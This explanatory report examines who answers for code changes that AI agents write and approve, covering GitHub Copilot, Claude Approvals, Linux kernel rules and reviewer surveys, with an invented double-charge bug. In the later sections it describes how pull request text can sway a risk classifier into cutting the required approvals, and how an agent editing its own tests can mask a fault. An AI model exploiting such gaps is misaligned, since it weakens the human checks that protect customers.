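# Who is accountable for a change that one AI agent wrote and another reviewed

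## How a change reaches production and what it means to answer for it

In code review, someone other than the author examines a change to a program before it joins the team's shared version. For decades the author and the reviewer were both people, but now either or both may be agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in several steps with tools such as a code editor, a test runner and an account on the team's code platform. If one agent writes a faulty change, a second accepts it and a customer loses money, somebody still has to explain what happened and put it right. Who that is depends partly on how the change reached production and partly on what people mean by answering for it.

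### From task to release

A team keeps its source code in a repository, a shared store that also holds the history of every edit. A change is a set of edits that somebody proposes, others review, and the team merges as one. On the code platform GitHub, a change typically passes through eight steps, and competing platforms have much the same steps under other names.

A change begins with a task. A developer used to pick one from a list of issues (bug reports and requests) and work out what to alter. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, a person can now assign an issue to Copilot, GitHub's AI tool, much as they would to a colleague. The agent can research the repository and draft a plan before it changes any code. An automation can also start the agent on a schedule or whenever someone opens an issue, so no person has to assign the particular task.

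The developer then created a branch, a separate line of work that leaves the shared version unchanged, edited the code there and saved the work in steps, each with a short message. Copilot does all of this in its own temporary environment, where it can also run the tests. Each session can last at most 59 minutes.

The finished branch goes into a pull request, the page where people propose, discuss, approve and merge a change. GitHub describes it as a place for line-by-line discussion, with the automated checks alongside. The engineer used to write the description, wait for responses and deal with them. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) describes a command that hands this work to Claude Code, the coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. The agent opens the pull request under the engineer's name, reviews the change and fixes the findings it judges valid. It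 then watches the page for up to seven days, working on failed checks, conflicts with other people's edits, and comments. A colleague's question may therefore reach the agent before it reaches the engineer.

Before agents, machines already ran the automated tests, but people wrote them and read the failures. Agents can now do both. By default, GitHub's automated workflows do not run on Copilot's edits until someone clicks a button, because, GitHub explains, those workflows can have access to secrets. A team can turn this requirement off. Even when it is on, Farrag and Saber (2026) observe in *Where Accountability Lives*, a study of coding agents' documentation and contract terms, that a user can meet it by clicking without reading.

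Review used to mean that a colleague read the diff, the display of removed and added lines, and left comments. GitHub also sells an agent for this, and since August 2026 it can automatically review pull requests that bots wrote, including Copilot's. According to GitHub's announcement, *Copilot code review* (2026), when a bot is the author and the review is requested automatically, there is no licensed user to attribute the review to, so GitHub bills the organisation. This billing rule was set before anyone had settled who is accountable for the review.

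Approval is separate from review. It is the platform's record that an account has accepted a change, and it does not show what the approver read or understood. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), dated 1 September, announced that the company's review agent can submit approvals that count towards the number a repository requires. The feature is off by default, and administrators who turn it on can restrict it to chosen parts of the codebase. In *How the Claude Code team does code review*, Wang (2026) describes a different approach at Anthropic, where a classifier sorts each change by risk to determine whether zero, one or two people must approve it. Some parts of the code always need a person's approval.

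Merging makes the change part of the shared codebase. Branch protection, a group of platform settings, blocks the merge until certain conditions are met, such as passing tests and one approval. Someone used to press a button to merge the change once those conditions were met, and on many repositories someone still does. Farrag and Saber report that, according to GitHub's documentation, Copilot's coding agent cannot approve or merge its own pull request. GitHub also documents a feature that lets a user tell a Copilot session to clear whatever is blocking a pull request and merge it as soon as the platform's rules allow.

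Release makes the merged code available to customers. In Wang's account, new Claude Code features go out behind a switch, and Anthropic's employees use them before they are gradually released to the public. The author of a change and the engineer on call watch for problems and can turn the switch off or undo the change. A good part of the human attention on that team now comes after the merge.

### What human review delivered before agents

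Review by people has never been very good at catching bugs, though all the evidence for this comes from teams in which people wrote the code. The practice began in the 1970s as the code inspection, a formal meeting, and moved to comments on a web page as teams spread out, according to *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (Dorner, Thode and colleagues, 2026). In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird studied the later form at Microsoft by observing, interviewing and surveying developers and managers, and by sorting 570 review comments by hand. Developers said they reviewed code mainly to find defects, but defects accounted for only 14 per cent of the comments and ranked fourth of nine categories, while improvements to the code made up 29 per cent. Teams also gained benefits they had not set out to get, as colleagues shared knowledge, learned what others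 were working on and suggested different solutions.

In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) found that components with thin review had more defects after release in three open-source projects, Qt, VTK and ITK. Their models associated low coverage, meaning that few of a component's changes were reviewed, with up to two additional defects in a component. Low participation, meaning that assigned reviewers hardly took part, was associated with up to five. These are associations in only three projects, and developers may well neglect the same components in other ways. The participation result matters later in this report because a change that someone approves without discussion is still recorded as reviewed.

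The two findings are consistent if the number of comments is a poor measure of what review does. A reviewer who struggles to follow a change and asks for it to be simpler may prevent a defect without logging one. Bacchelli and Bird concluded that understanding the change was the key part of reviewing.

That understanding depended on reviewers keeping pace with the people writing code. Osmani (2026) argues in *Agentic Code Review* that human review worked by accident, because senior engineers could read code faster than junior engineers could write it. Reviewers can't keep pace with agents, which write code faster than anyone can read it.

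### A payment that goes through twice

The fault in this example is invented but ordinary. An online shop runs a payment service, a program that asks a card processor to take, say, £40 from a customer. Sometimes the processor takes the money but its reply never arrives. This looks the same to the service as a failed charge, so it tries again, using code that programmers call retry logic. To avoid charging the customer twice, the service attaches a unique reference to each purchase. If the processor receives the same reference again, it repeats its first reply without making another charge.

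Customers have been complaining about failed payments, and an engineer asks an agent to make the service retry more persistently. The agent rewrites the retry loop and moves the line that creates the reference from before the loop to inside it. Every attempt now gets a new reference, so the processor treats it as a new purchase. The tests pass because their simulated processor either accepts or refuses a charge, and never takes the money without responding. A second agent reviews the pull request, finds no fault and approves it. The repository requires one approval, so the platform merges the change, and it reaches production the same afternoon. The next time the network slows down, the service retries payments that have already gone through, and several hundred people are charged twice.

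Five candidates might have to answer for this:

- The engineer who gave the task. The instruction was sensible, and the engineer never opened the diff.
- Whoever enabled agent approval, perhaps an administrator who did it months earlier for the whole repository and did not exclude the payment code.
- The team that owns the service, which wrote the tests and left out the case of the missing reply.
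- The firm, which took the customers' money and chose to ship changes this way.
- The vendor that supplied the agents, or two vendors if the writing agent and the reviewing agent came from different companies.

### What answering involves

The most useful definition of accountability comes from the study of government. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), written about the institutions of the European Union, defines it as a relationship between an actor, the person or organisation whose conduct is in question, and a forum, which is whoever may ask about that conduct, such as a manager, a court, an auditor or a professional body. The actor has to explain and justify the conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. An arrangement that lacks any of these is weaker than accountability. Publishing information, for example, is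 only transparency, because no particular forum has to examine it. A complete log of what two agents did to the payment service would help a forum a great deal, but keeping one isn't enough to make anyone accountable.

Bovens includes consequences in his definition of accountability, though some scholars would stop at explanation and debate. The possibility of a sanction, even one that nobody imposes, separates being held to account from volunteering information. This condition rules out both agents as the accountable party, because although they can explain the edit fluently, they cannot lose a job, pay a fine or carry a damaged reputation into their next post. Dorner and colleagues likewise describe review tools as unable to bear responsibility themselves.

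In ordinary speech, "answering for" the double charge covers three duties that can fall on different people. Someone has to explain what the change was for, why the reference moved and why nobody noticed. Someone has to repair the damage by restoring the old code, finding the affected customers and refunding them. And someone may have to bear a penalty, such as a fine, a lost contract or a bad performance review. The engineer on call may do most of the repair despite having had no part in the fault. The engineer who gave the task is the natural person to explain the change, but never read the diff and so can explain the request but not the code. Bovens also separates repair from penalty, using the example of the ombudsman, an official who in many countries cannot formally punish anyone but can still be very effective in getting people redress. Agents can do part of the explaining and much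 of the repair, but the penalty still falls on people and firms.

The forum, meaning whoever is owed an account, matters as much as the duty to give one. A customer who has paid twice deals with the shop, and so would a regulator. It makes little difference to them whether a person, an agent or nobody read the diff. Bovens calls this corporate accountability. Outsiders treat the organisation as a single actor and don't have to find the individual inside it. In a related arrangement, which he calls hierarchical, the head of the organisation faces the outside world and takes the blame, while staff answer to their superiors. A middle manager therefore answers to superiors and also acts as the forum for subordinates.

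Inside the firm, however, it matters who read the diff. Bovens thinks individual accountability is the morally better approach here. It judges each person on what they contributed, as a medical tribunal judges a doctor. The firm's public and internal answers can therefore differ. The shop might refund everyone within a day, apologise in its own name, and conclude that no employee did anything wrong. Or it might tell the public there was a technical error and dismiss the engineer. The vendor doesn't fit neatly into either setting. It is outside the firm, but its product helped cause the harm, and what it owes the firm is mainly a matter of contract.

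### Many hands or a responsibility gap

Scholars have described two ways a search for the responsible person can fail. The older is the problem of many hands, which Bovens credits to a 1980 article by the political theorist Dennis Thompson on the moral responsibility of public officials. Many people handle a government decision before it takes effect. Some of those who shaped it have left by the time it goes wrong, others only followed existing practice, and an outsider can hardly work out who contributed what. Bovens writes of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". The difficulty, which can arise without AI agents, is that each person's share is real but small, and often defensible on its own.

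The term "responsibility gap" comes from the philosopher Andreas Matthias. Farrag and Saber say that such a gap arises when an operator cannot fully predict what a system will do. The conditions for holding a person responsible are then not met, and the machine cannot bear responsibility either. Unlike the problem of many hands, where several people each answer for a part of the harm, a true gap leaves no person to answer for it, however well investigators do their work.

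The double charge is a case of many hands. The other reading has some merit, since the engineer could not have predicted that a request for persistence would move that particular line. But the agent's output was a few lines of readable text, and anyone with access could have inspected it before it affected a customer's money. The unpredictable system's change reached production only because people chose to require one approval, to let an agent give it, to leave payment code within that agent's reach, and to test against a processor that always replies.

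The argument for a gap gets stronger as volume rises, because the chance to inspect changes matters little if nobody could use it. Wang calls line-by-line human review close to impossible at the pace agents now work, with changes to Anthropic's main repository rising from about 2,500 a day in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. But a firm chooses that pace. An administrator who lets an agent approve edits to a payment service can foresee that one will eventually be bad, even if an engineer has no way of knowing which. People can therefore answer for the double charge, and a team can agree in advance how to divide that duty among them.

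## The rule that the person behind the agent owns the change

Author ownership is the simplest agreement. One person, whoever directs the agent or merges its work, answers for the whole change as if they had written it. GitHub tells developers that they are responsible for any code they commit (save to the repository's history), even if AI generated it. A team can adopt this rule without buying or building anything, because most teams already treated human-written code this way. But an owner is likely to know much less about code an agent wrote than about code they wrote themselves.

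### What the owner takes on

For most changes, the same person gives the agent its task, opens the pull request and merges it, so nobody has to decide which of these acts makes someone the author. But the rules differ on this. GitHub ties responsibility to the commit. Bakker (2026), in *How (not) to use AI for pull requests and code reviews*, assigns it to the developer who creates the pull request. The Claude Code team's rule, a heading in Wang's account, is "You land it, you own it", where "land" means merge.

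The owner has to understand the change before the merge. According to GitHub, this includes knowing what the code does and making sure it fits the rest of the codebase. Bakker also includes knowing the change's risks and making sure it gets a suitable amount of testing, which the developer may hand to an agent.

The author's duty continues after release. An author who shares responsibility for monitoring the change with the on-call engineer, as on the Claude Code team, has to be reachable. Months later, somebody may need to change the code and will want to ask the author why it works as it does.

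Some owners can't explain their changes. manager.dev's *The "I don't know, Claude wrote this" pandemic* describes a reviewer who spends fifteen minutes on a pull request of more than a thousand lines, asks its author a basic question about the architecture, and gets the reply in the title. The newsletter argues that the engineer opened the pull request and therefore wrote it. By Bovens's definition, this engineer has failed to give an account, even if the code works. The immediate consequence is usually a delay to the change, judging by what reviewers say in the survey described below.

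### The Linux kernel's human signature

The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on most of the world's servers, has a strict written version of the rule. Contributors send changes, called patches, to maintainers, who decide what enters each part of the project. Every patch carries a "Signed-off-by" line with the name of a person, who by adding it certifies a short statement called the Developer Certificate of Origin. As halfbuilt's *linux kernel ai coding assistant attribution rules* explains, the signer attests to having the right to submit the code. The certificate covers the code's origin and whether its licence allows the kernel to use it, so someone could truthfully sign for a patch that doesn't work.

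The duty to check the code comes from a separate document, the Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants*. It forbids AI agents from adding the Signed-off-by line, because only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. The human submitter must review all AI-generated code, ensure it complies with the licence, add their own Signed-off-by line and take full responsibility for the contribution. An assistant that finds a bug should try to reproduce it, write and test a fix, and state plainly what it could not build or test. It should then leave the result to a person and "must never send anything itself".

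This policy came out of a maintainers' meeting in late 2025. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), they agreed that human accountability for patches was non-negotiable, that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome, and that contributors should disclose their tools. The document appeared with Linux 7.0 in 2026, and at first contributors were also asked to identify the AI in a separate "Assisted-by" tag.

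In July, *[PATCH] coding-assistants* (Corbet, 2026) proposed that the tag stop naming particular models, and noted that at least one maintainer was already stripping it from patches. By October the maintainers had decided to drop the requirement, as Posch (2026) reports in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*. They still want to know how a contributor made a patch, but the contributor can explain that in the covering message. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, objects that when serious defects turn up, it will be hard to find out whether AI wrote the code. That is a problem for anyone studying how well agents perform, but it matters less for accountability, since the same person has to answer for the patch with or without the tag.

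AI policies in other open-source projects also require human involvement more often than disclosure. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a count by Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred repositories they examined on GitHub. Of those policies, 78 per cent permitted AI-assisted contributions, 74 per cent required human involvement and 51 per cent required disclosure.

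### Reading every line or knowing the effects

Anyone who submits a change to the kernel has to review all of the generated code. Bakker asks less of developers, who need not know each line but do need to know about changes to public interfaces (the parts that other programs rely on), changes in behaviour, and any gaps. Bakker would merge many pull requests with no further review if the description covers what changed and why, the team trusts its members, and the automated checks are good enough.

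The Claude Code team is also closer to this position. Wang thinks that knowing whether a person has read a change gives only a rough idea of how risky it is. The team wants to merge most pull requests with at most one human involved, who can be the author, as long as faults and reverts don't increase. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that the team also claims nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase.

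The two standards suit different settings. Kernel maintainers accept patches from strangers, and the resulting code runs on machines they will never see. The Claude Code team members are colleagues who can turn off a new feature soon after it fails. Reading is also harder to enforce, because a signature looks the same whether or not the signer read the patch, while a colleague can check whether an owner understands a change's effects by asking.

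However, it is hard to know a change's effects without reading the code. Those effects depend on code elsewhere, and an owner who doesn't understand that code has to rely on the agent's description. People who delegate the writing also seem to learn less about the result. *Own the Outer Loop* (Osmani, 2026) describes a randomised trial at Anthropic in which engineers who worked through AI scored 50 per cent on a comprehension quiz, against 67 per cent for those who did not. An owner under the looser standard, which doesn't require reading the code, may therefore overestimate how much they understand, so somebody needs to ask whether they understand the change before it is merged.

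### What reviewers want from the person who prompted the agent

Rahman, Alam and colleagues asked reviewers about this directly in two papers from October 2026. *Plausible Is Not Enough* covers trust and evidence, and *Who Pays the Review Cost?* covers which pull requests get a reviewer's time and what seems fair. Both report 239 practitioners from 31 countries, drawn from 261 responses, with the same breakdown of backgrounds, so they appear to rest on one survey and not to be independent evidence.

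The researchers recruited people from projects where agents were known to contribute, from other established open-source projects, and through LinkedIn. About 78 per cent had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. In the trust study, each person answered matched questions about pull requests written by human developers and those generated mainly by AI.

| Respondents' answers | Human-written | AI-written |
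|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust in the code | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Approve mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approve mainly because they can reason through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Block approval while a doubt remains | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Stop reviewing because ownership is unclear | 14.6% | 29.3% |
| Want a summary of what AI generated and what a person edited | 11.7% | 35.6% |
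| Want an explicit statement of ownership | 16.3% | 33.9% |

The statement of ownership read "I can explain and maintain this change." Demand for it was twice as high for AI-written changes as for human-written ones, while demand for a named maintenance owner was about the same, at 12.6 per cent for AI-written changes and 13.8 per cent for human-written ones. Reviewers apparently want someone to state that they understand the change, not just to be named as its owner.

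They do not seem confident that the prompter can explain it, either. When the logic is difficult, 70.9 per cent would ask a human author to clarify it, but only 50 per cent would ask the person who prompted an agent. Rahman and colleagues call the prompter a partial substitute for an author, someone who can take responsibility but can't necessarily explain the code. Still, 57.5 per cent said the prompter's expertise influenced their initial trust in an AI-written change, while 32.3 per cent said the tool's reputation did.

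The study of how reviewers decide what to look at, known as triage, found that they apply similar tests before they start. Two-thirds wanted the automated checks to pass first, 41.8 per cent wanted evidence that a known human would maintain the code, and 64.9 per cent put off pull requests with vague or generic AI-written descriptions. Passing the checks was not always enough for reviewers to accept a change. If a change claimed only to reorganise code without altering its behaviour, 52.3 per cent would probably accept it without further explanation if a human wrote it, compared with 19.7 per cent if an AI did.

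Few respondents wanted to reject AI-written work outright. If a newcomer seemed to be submitting AI output and moving on, 55.6 per cent would first ask the person to demonstrate understanding. Only 12.6 per cent would close a pull request that looked like unmodified AI output. Conduct during the review mattered to more respondents than an active GitHub profile did. A professional response to initial feedback carried a lot of weight with 82.4 per cent, and an active profile with 23.4 per cent. One respondent gave effort as the reason, objecting to a change that "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour".

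These findings are all self-reported. The questions about human-written work always came first, and the triage study's wording put somewhat more weight on human explanation when the code came from AI, so Rahman and colleagues treat those gaps as upper limits on the effect of authorship alone. However, in an experiment cited in the trust paper, Singh and colleagues told 385 developers that a revision came from a human or from AI, and found no statistically supported effect on whether the developers accepted it. The survey is better evidence of what reviewers want from a prompter than of how they behave when no prompter answers. They want a small change, an explanation specific to the project, tests aimed at the risky part, and a person who replies and will still be there afterwards.

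### Cases that strain the rule

A scheduled agent can choose its own task, so no person is obviously behind the change. In a similar case at Anthropic, a teammate's agent found and fixed an issue that an employee named Cat had not yet dealt with. According to O'Reilly, she learned of the fix only because her own agent found that his had already landed the change. Under "You land it, you own it", the teammate presumably owns the fix, whether or not he knew about it. The kernel avoids this problem by forbidding assistants to send anything, so a person always has to do it. A team that wants scheduled agents could name an owner when it sets up each schedule, and stop the schedule if that person leaves.

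An author may also read the code and still not know what merged. If an agent handles the follow-up to a review, as Osmani recommends, it may change the pull request while the author is away. InfoQ mentions one pull request that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. The rule means little here unless it applies to the version that merges and the author reads whatever changed since they last looked. An author who never read any version still owns the change, but their promise to repair any damage is more credible than a promise to explain it.

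Suppose an engineer directs forty sessions that each produce a change in a day, and spends ten minutes on each change. That takes six hours and forty minutes, before any time for deciding what to build or answering colleagues. Osmani observes that starting more agents is easy but doesn't give a person more attention. He proposes that people set the constraints, read a sample of the output, make sure the system keeps evidence, and decide what may enter production. This is a reasonable way to work, but the engineer then answers for a system of checks, much as a factory manager does, rather than for each line as if they had written it. A team that works like this would do better to agree openly which changes the owner will read in full.

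The person who gives an agent a task and the person who merges the change may be different. For example, a support manager might ask an agent to fix a customer's problem, and an engineer might merge the agent's pull request. Under the Claude Code team's slogan, the engineer owns the change. Under Bakker's rule, the owner is whoever created the pull request, which here is the agent, and GitHub's rule has the same problem if the agent made the commit. Only the engineer could refuse the finished code, and that power is what protects customers, so the engineer is the better owner as long as they can really refuse. The manager should still have to explain the request, because no one else knows why the change was needed.

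### Ownership and control

The best argument for a single named owner is that everybody knows whom to ask after a failure, so nobody has to search among the person who assigned the task, the administrator, the service team and the vendor for someone willing to explain it. Osmani defends the rule by arguing that before an agent's work reaches users, someone must be able to say why it should exist, why it is safe enough and what they will do if it is wrong.

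Photoroom's *senior claude reviewer is not a good use of engineering talent* accepts part of this rule. When a serious system fails and a regulator asks who approved it, the essay says, the organisation will still look for a responsible person or team, and "the workflow" will not be an acceptable answer. It objects to holding engineers accountable when their only role is to approve the work at the end, because they "would bear responsibility without having had control". By then an implementation exists, and rejecting it feels like holding everyone up.

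Photoroom is concerned about learning as well as unfairness, because the lesson of a failure has to reach someone who can change the process. An engineer at the end of the process can promise to look harder next time, but can't improve the instructions, the tests or the agent's permissions. The same failure is then likely to happen again under another engineer's name. A later section covers cases in which people with little control were blamed.

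This is a good objection to one way of applying the rule. The rule should otherwise apply only when the owner has a say in what the agent may do, enough time to understand the result, and the freedom to refuse it. Bakker's developer has most of this, because they chose the task and the tests and decided when to open the pull request. An engineer whose manager expects forty merges a day has very little. If that engineer would have gotten into trouble for holding a change back, calling them its owner mainly protects the manager.

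### Who owns the double charge

Under author ownership, the engineer who asked for more persistent retries owns the change. "You land it, you own it" gives no clear answer if taken literally, because the platform, not a person, merged the change once the second agent had approved it. But the engineer still directed the writing agent, and nobody else was in a position to know both that the change existed and what it was for.

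The engineer was at fault under the kernel's standard before any customer paid twice, because they never opened the diff. But reading it might not have helped, because the agent moved one line into a loop, and a tired reader could easily mistake that for tidying. Bakker's standard might have worked better, because it directs attention to what the change does and what could go wrong. An engineer who asked whether a retry could charge the customer again would have had a good chance of finding the bug, and could have asked for a test in which the processor takes the money and never replies.

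After release, the engineer should promptly explain the fault and help restore the old code. Watching the service that afternoon would not have revealed the fault, because it appears only when the network slows down. An owner who understood the risk would have set up an alert for any order charged twice.

Whether the engineer should also be penalized depends on what the shop had asked of them. If it expected engineers to check changes to payment code and gave them time to do it, the engineer neglected a duty. If it had turned on agent approval so that engineers could stop opening diffs, the engineer did what the shop intended, and most of the blame belongs to whoever chose that arrangement for payment code.

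## Reviewer sign-off and when an agent's approval counts

Author ownership gives the shop one engineer to question about the double charge, but it doesn't require anyone else to look at the change. Reviewer sign-off requires a party other than the author to accept a change before it can merge. Many teams already enforce this with a platform setting that requires one approval, which used to come from a colleague. Now that an agent can give that approval, a team has to decide which changes still need a person's approval.

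### What the second party's approval is for

Authors tend to read their own work as they meant it, so a second reader may notice what they forgot. The rule also provides separation of duties, a control that stops one party from both making and approving a change, so a careless or dishonest engineer can't alter a payment service alone. Auditors mostly care about this second purpose, and a later section covers their standards.

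An approver answers for less than an author does. In Bovens's terms, both are actors who may have to explain their conduct, but the approver only has to explain how they checked the change, including what they looked at, what they asked and why they were satisfied. A colleague who approved the payment change should be able to say whether they noticed the reference moving into the loop, but need not explain why the shop wanted more retries. The approval also means very little if the approver was not free to refuse.

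Agents make it harder to identify the second party. If an engineer asks an agent for a change and then approves the result, the platform shows two accounts, but only one person has considered the change.

Farrag and Saber separate two questions: whether a mechanism forces a check before the merge, and whether a person performs that check. A required approval forces a check even if an agent is allowed to give it, while advice to read the diff is meant for a person, who can ignore it. Of the four tools whose documentation they studied, two require a person to act at the merge, one documents an agent that can approve changes, and one only gives advice. Teams have at least four arrangements to choose from, and many use different ones for different parts of their code.

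### A person must approve

In the oldest form of sign-off, a colleague reads the diff and accepts it. GitHub has adapted this to its own coding agent, so the person who asked Copilot for a change cannot give the required approval. The rule in effect treats that person as an author, even though Copilot wrote the code.

GitHub can apply this protection only when it can identify the work as an agent's. Pipeline Mag's *Agent Approvals Logged as the Tech Lead's* (2026), an AI-generated article, reports that the protection does not extend to other companies' agents when they use a person's login. GitHub can then identify only the person.

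At the shop, a second engineer would have had to open the payment change. An engineer who had dealt with duplicate charges before would probably have stopped at the moved line, but one approving their twentieth small change of the day might not have. Requiring a second person's approval guarantees that somebody had the chance to refuse the change, and two people would have had something to explain after the failure, but it doesn't guarantee that either of them understood the change.

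### An agent comments and a person approves

A team can keep requiring human approval and have an agent help the approver, as GitHub does by default. Every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve, but GitHub specifies that the assessment alone does not count towards the merge requirements.

Anthropic's review agent had the same limit at first. The company's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* said the agent would not approve pull requests, because "that's still a human call". The share of Anthropic's pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16 per cent before the company used the agent to 54 per cent afterwards. This gives authors and approvers much more to consider, but the figures don't measure how many faults the comments prevented.

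Teams usually choose this arrangement because people and agents are good at different parts of the job. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop*, a guide for teams, has agents run the same checks on every pull request and rank their findings. People then judge whether the change fulfills the plan's intent and whether the risk is acceptable. The guide also calls for branch protection that requires approval from a code owner, someone listed in the repository as responsible for the changed files.

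*Human in the Middle*, a guide from the web engineering firm Tag1, describes a stricter version. GitHub lets a reviewer write comments that stay private until the reviewer submits them. Tag1 has the agent draft its comments this way, under the reviewer's account. The reviewer then edits, deletes or adds comments, can ask the agent to check the edited draft, and submits the result, so a named person has chosen to publish every word. Tag1 recommends this when a client is paying the reviewer to check code before it reaches the client's live site.

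The method works best when the agent has found something. In the double-charge case, the reviewing agent found no fault, so the private draft would have been empty. An empty draft can mean that the code is sound or that the agent missed a problem, and the reviewer cannot tell which without reading the diff. Nobody else can tell afterwards how carefully the reviewer read it before submitting the review.

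Some evidence also suggests that agents' comments draw reviewers' attention to the wrong things. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which reviewers with AI help reported more of the minor issues but no more of the serious defects. A reviewer at the shop might therefore have looked at the agent's remarks about variable names for ten minutes. Anthropic's question about acceptable risk would have been more useful, because it leads the reviewer to consider what happens when a payment goes through but the reply doesn't arrive.

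### An agent approves low-risk changes

In this arrangement, the agent's approval counts. Copilot's approval has been able to count since September if an administrator allows it. If anyone adds commits after Copilot approves, GitHub dismisses the approval, as it would a person's, and someone can ask Copilot to review the new version. Cursor, another coding tool, bases approval on risk rather than on files. According to Farrag and Saber, its documentation describes an agent that approves changes below a risk threshold set by a person.

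Anthropic followed on 23 November with a set of three agents called Claude Ship. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026) describes one agent that reviews pull requests, a second that fixes problems and is designed not to approve or merge, and a third, Claude Approvals, that decides what may merge under a policy file in the repository. Each rule names some files, the number of people who must approve changes to them, and whether Claude may also approve. When several rules cover a change, the strictest applies.

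The three products differ in who can turn agent approval on.

| Tool | When the agent can approve | Who sets the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot code review | When approvals are on and the change is within the permitted file paths | Organisation and repository administrators, unless the enterprise has ruled it out |
| Cursor | When the change is below the risk threshold | Whoever configures the threshold |
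| Claude Approvals | When every rule that applies lets Claude approve | Anyone who can merge a policy file into the shared version; an owner of the organisation's Claude account can turn it off |

The administrator who sets when an agent's approval counts is deciding about changes that nobody has written yet. At a shop that merges fifty changes a day, one setting covers more than a thousand changes in a month. If the administrator draws the boundary in the wrong place, the setting lets through every bad change of that kind until somebody notices, whereas an ordinary approver's mistake lets through only one. The administrator should therefore be able to explain the setting as an author explains a change, including which files it covers, why an agent's check is enough for them, and when someone will look at the setting again.

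The company in *We don't require human review on most PRs anymore* classifies each change as low or high risk. A low-risk change needs one approval, from a person or an agent, while a high-risk change needs approval from a person other than the author. The script that classifies changes is itself high risk, so nobody can loosen the criteria without another person's agreement. *RADAR at Meta* (2026) reports that Meta's automatic review system, RADAR, lets each team set its own risk policy for each directory. This leaves the choice to people who know the code, but one team can be much laxer than another.

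A Claude Approvals policy can permit more than the person who wrote it intended. Anthropic's product documentation, *Claude Approvals*, warns that a pull request can merge when nobody but its author has looked at it. The author can count as one of the people a rule requires, and Claude's approval can also satisfy an older GitHub setting that requires one approval. A change can then merge without a colleague looking at it, even if the team chose the older setting to prevent that. A rule that lets Claude approve also doesn't start a review, so without a further condition, Claude can approve a change that nothing has reviewed.

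Mawer (2026), in a critique also titled *Claude Approvals*, objects to the permissive policy that the documentation offers as a starting point. Once Claude's review passes, the policy requires approval from only one person, who can be the author. The product always requires a person to approve changes to the policy itself and a few related files, but these don't include the files that give agents their instructions. An author could therefore change how a team's agents behave without another person seeing the change.

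Mawer also worries about classifiers, models that judge something about a change, such as how risky it is. Anthropic's documentation acknowledges that the text of a pull request can influence a classifier's answer and so reduce the number of approvals a change needs. Mawer would therefore let classifiers add reviewers but never remove them, because adding a second reviewer unnecessarily wastes only a few minutes, while people may not notice that one was wrongly removed until the damage is done.

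This rule is sensible and still leaves plenty for agents to approve, because a team can list the safe files itself, but the list has to be right. If the shop had excluded its payment folder from agent approval, the change that caused the double charge would have needed a person's approval. That exclusion would have missed the retry loop, though, if the loop sat in a general networking library that the payment service used. A classifier that detected the connection could have added a reviewer, while one based mainly on the size of the change would have rated the few edited lines low risk.

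The shop's actual setting was looser than any of these. It let an agent approve every change, with no file list, threshold or classifier to distinguish a payment change from a spelling correction.

### No approval, and tests decide

Some teams let a change merge without any approval if the automated checks pass. Claude Approvals also allows this: a rule can require no human approvers, so a change that a bot wrote can merge without anyone having looked at it. The policy cannot depend on test results, so Anthropic tells teams to keep their tests as a separate required check in GitHub. A team that forgets could let changes merge with neither human review nor passing tests.

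Bronsdon (2026) argues for something close to this in *My Robot Army*. Bronsdon no longer reads code, but defines the task, has agents produce and verify evidence that the result works, and questions another model about the exceptions. Bronsdon urges readers to do the same unless they work on truly critical systems. An online shop's payment code is not life-threatening, but several hundred customers who had paid twice would probably consider it critical.

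This arrangement is reasonable for many changes. A good test runs the same way every time, and a team can read it in advance to see exactly what it covers. But a test covers only the cases somebody thought of. The shop's simulated processor always replied, so the double charge would have passed the tests however many times they ran.

The people who write and accept the tests are therefore the real second party. If the same agent can edit the code and its tests in one pull request, there may be no second party, because an agent that misunderstands what a retry should do can write a test that confirms the misunderstanding. A team that relies on tests for payment code would do well to require a person's approval for changes to the tests, even if it requires none for the code.

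### How the Claude Code team combines the arrangements

The Claude Code team uses several of these arrangements at once. Wang describes a series of layers, each catching some problems and missing others.

The first comes before the pull request exists. Claude runs the tests, the build and a linter (a program that flags suspicious code). A second agent then reviews the diff in a fresh context, without the conversation in which the first agent wrote the code. It can't pick up the first agent's assumptions from that conversation, though it may share them for other reasons.

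Once the pull request is open, required tests run on several platforms, and a failure blocks the merge. Meanwhile, several agents look for bugs in parallel. Verifier agents then vote on each suspected bug, and the findings that survive appear on the pull request in order of severity. A separate review looks for security problems. An open finding from either review also blocks the merge. The voting protects authors from false alarms, but verifiers only consider bugs that the searching agents report, so they would not have caught the moved reference if all of those agents had overlooked it.

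The risk classifier then sets how many people must approve. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, a response to the team's account, paddo (2026) adds that people must approve changes to billing, the program's automatic updater and the files that control its tests. An agent's approval never counts as a person's. The shop's change would have needed a person's approval under this policy, whatever the agents concluded.

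After approval, the change joins a merge queue, which repeats the checks with the change applied to the newest shared version, because two changes that each work alone can fail together. The last layer is rollback, which restores the old code. This works well for a broken menu but is less effective for a bug that charges customers twice, because it stops further double charges without refunding the earlier ones.

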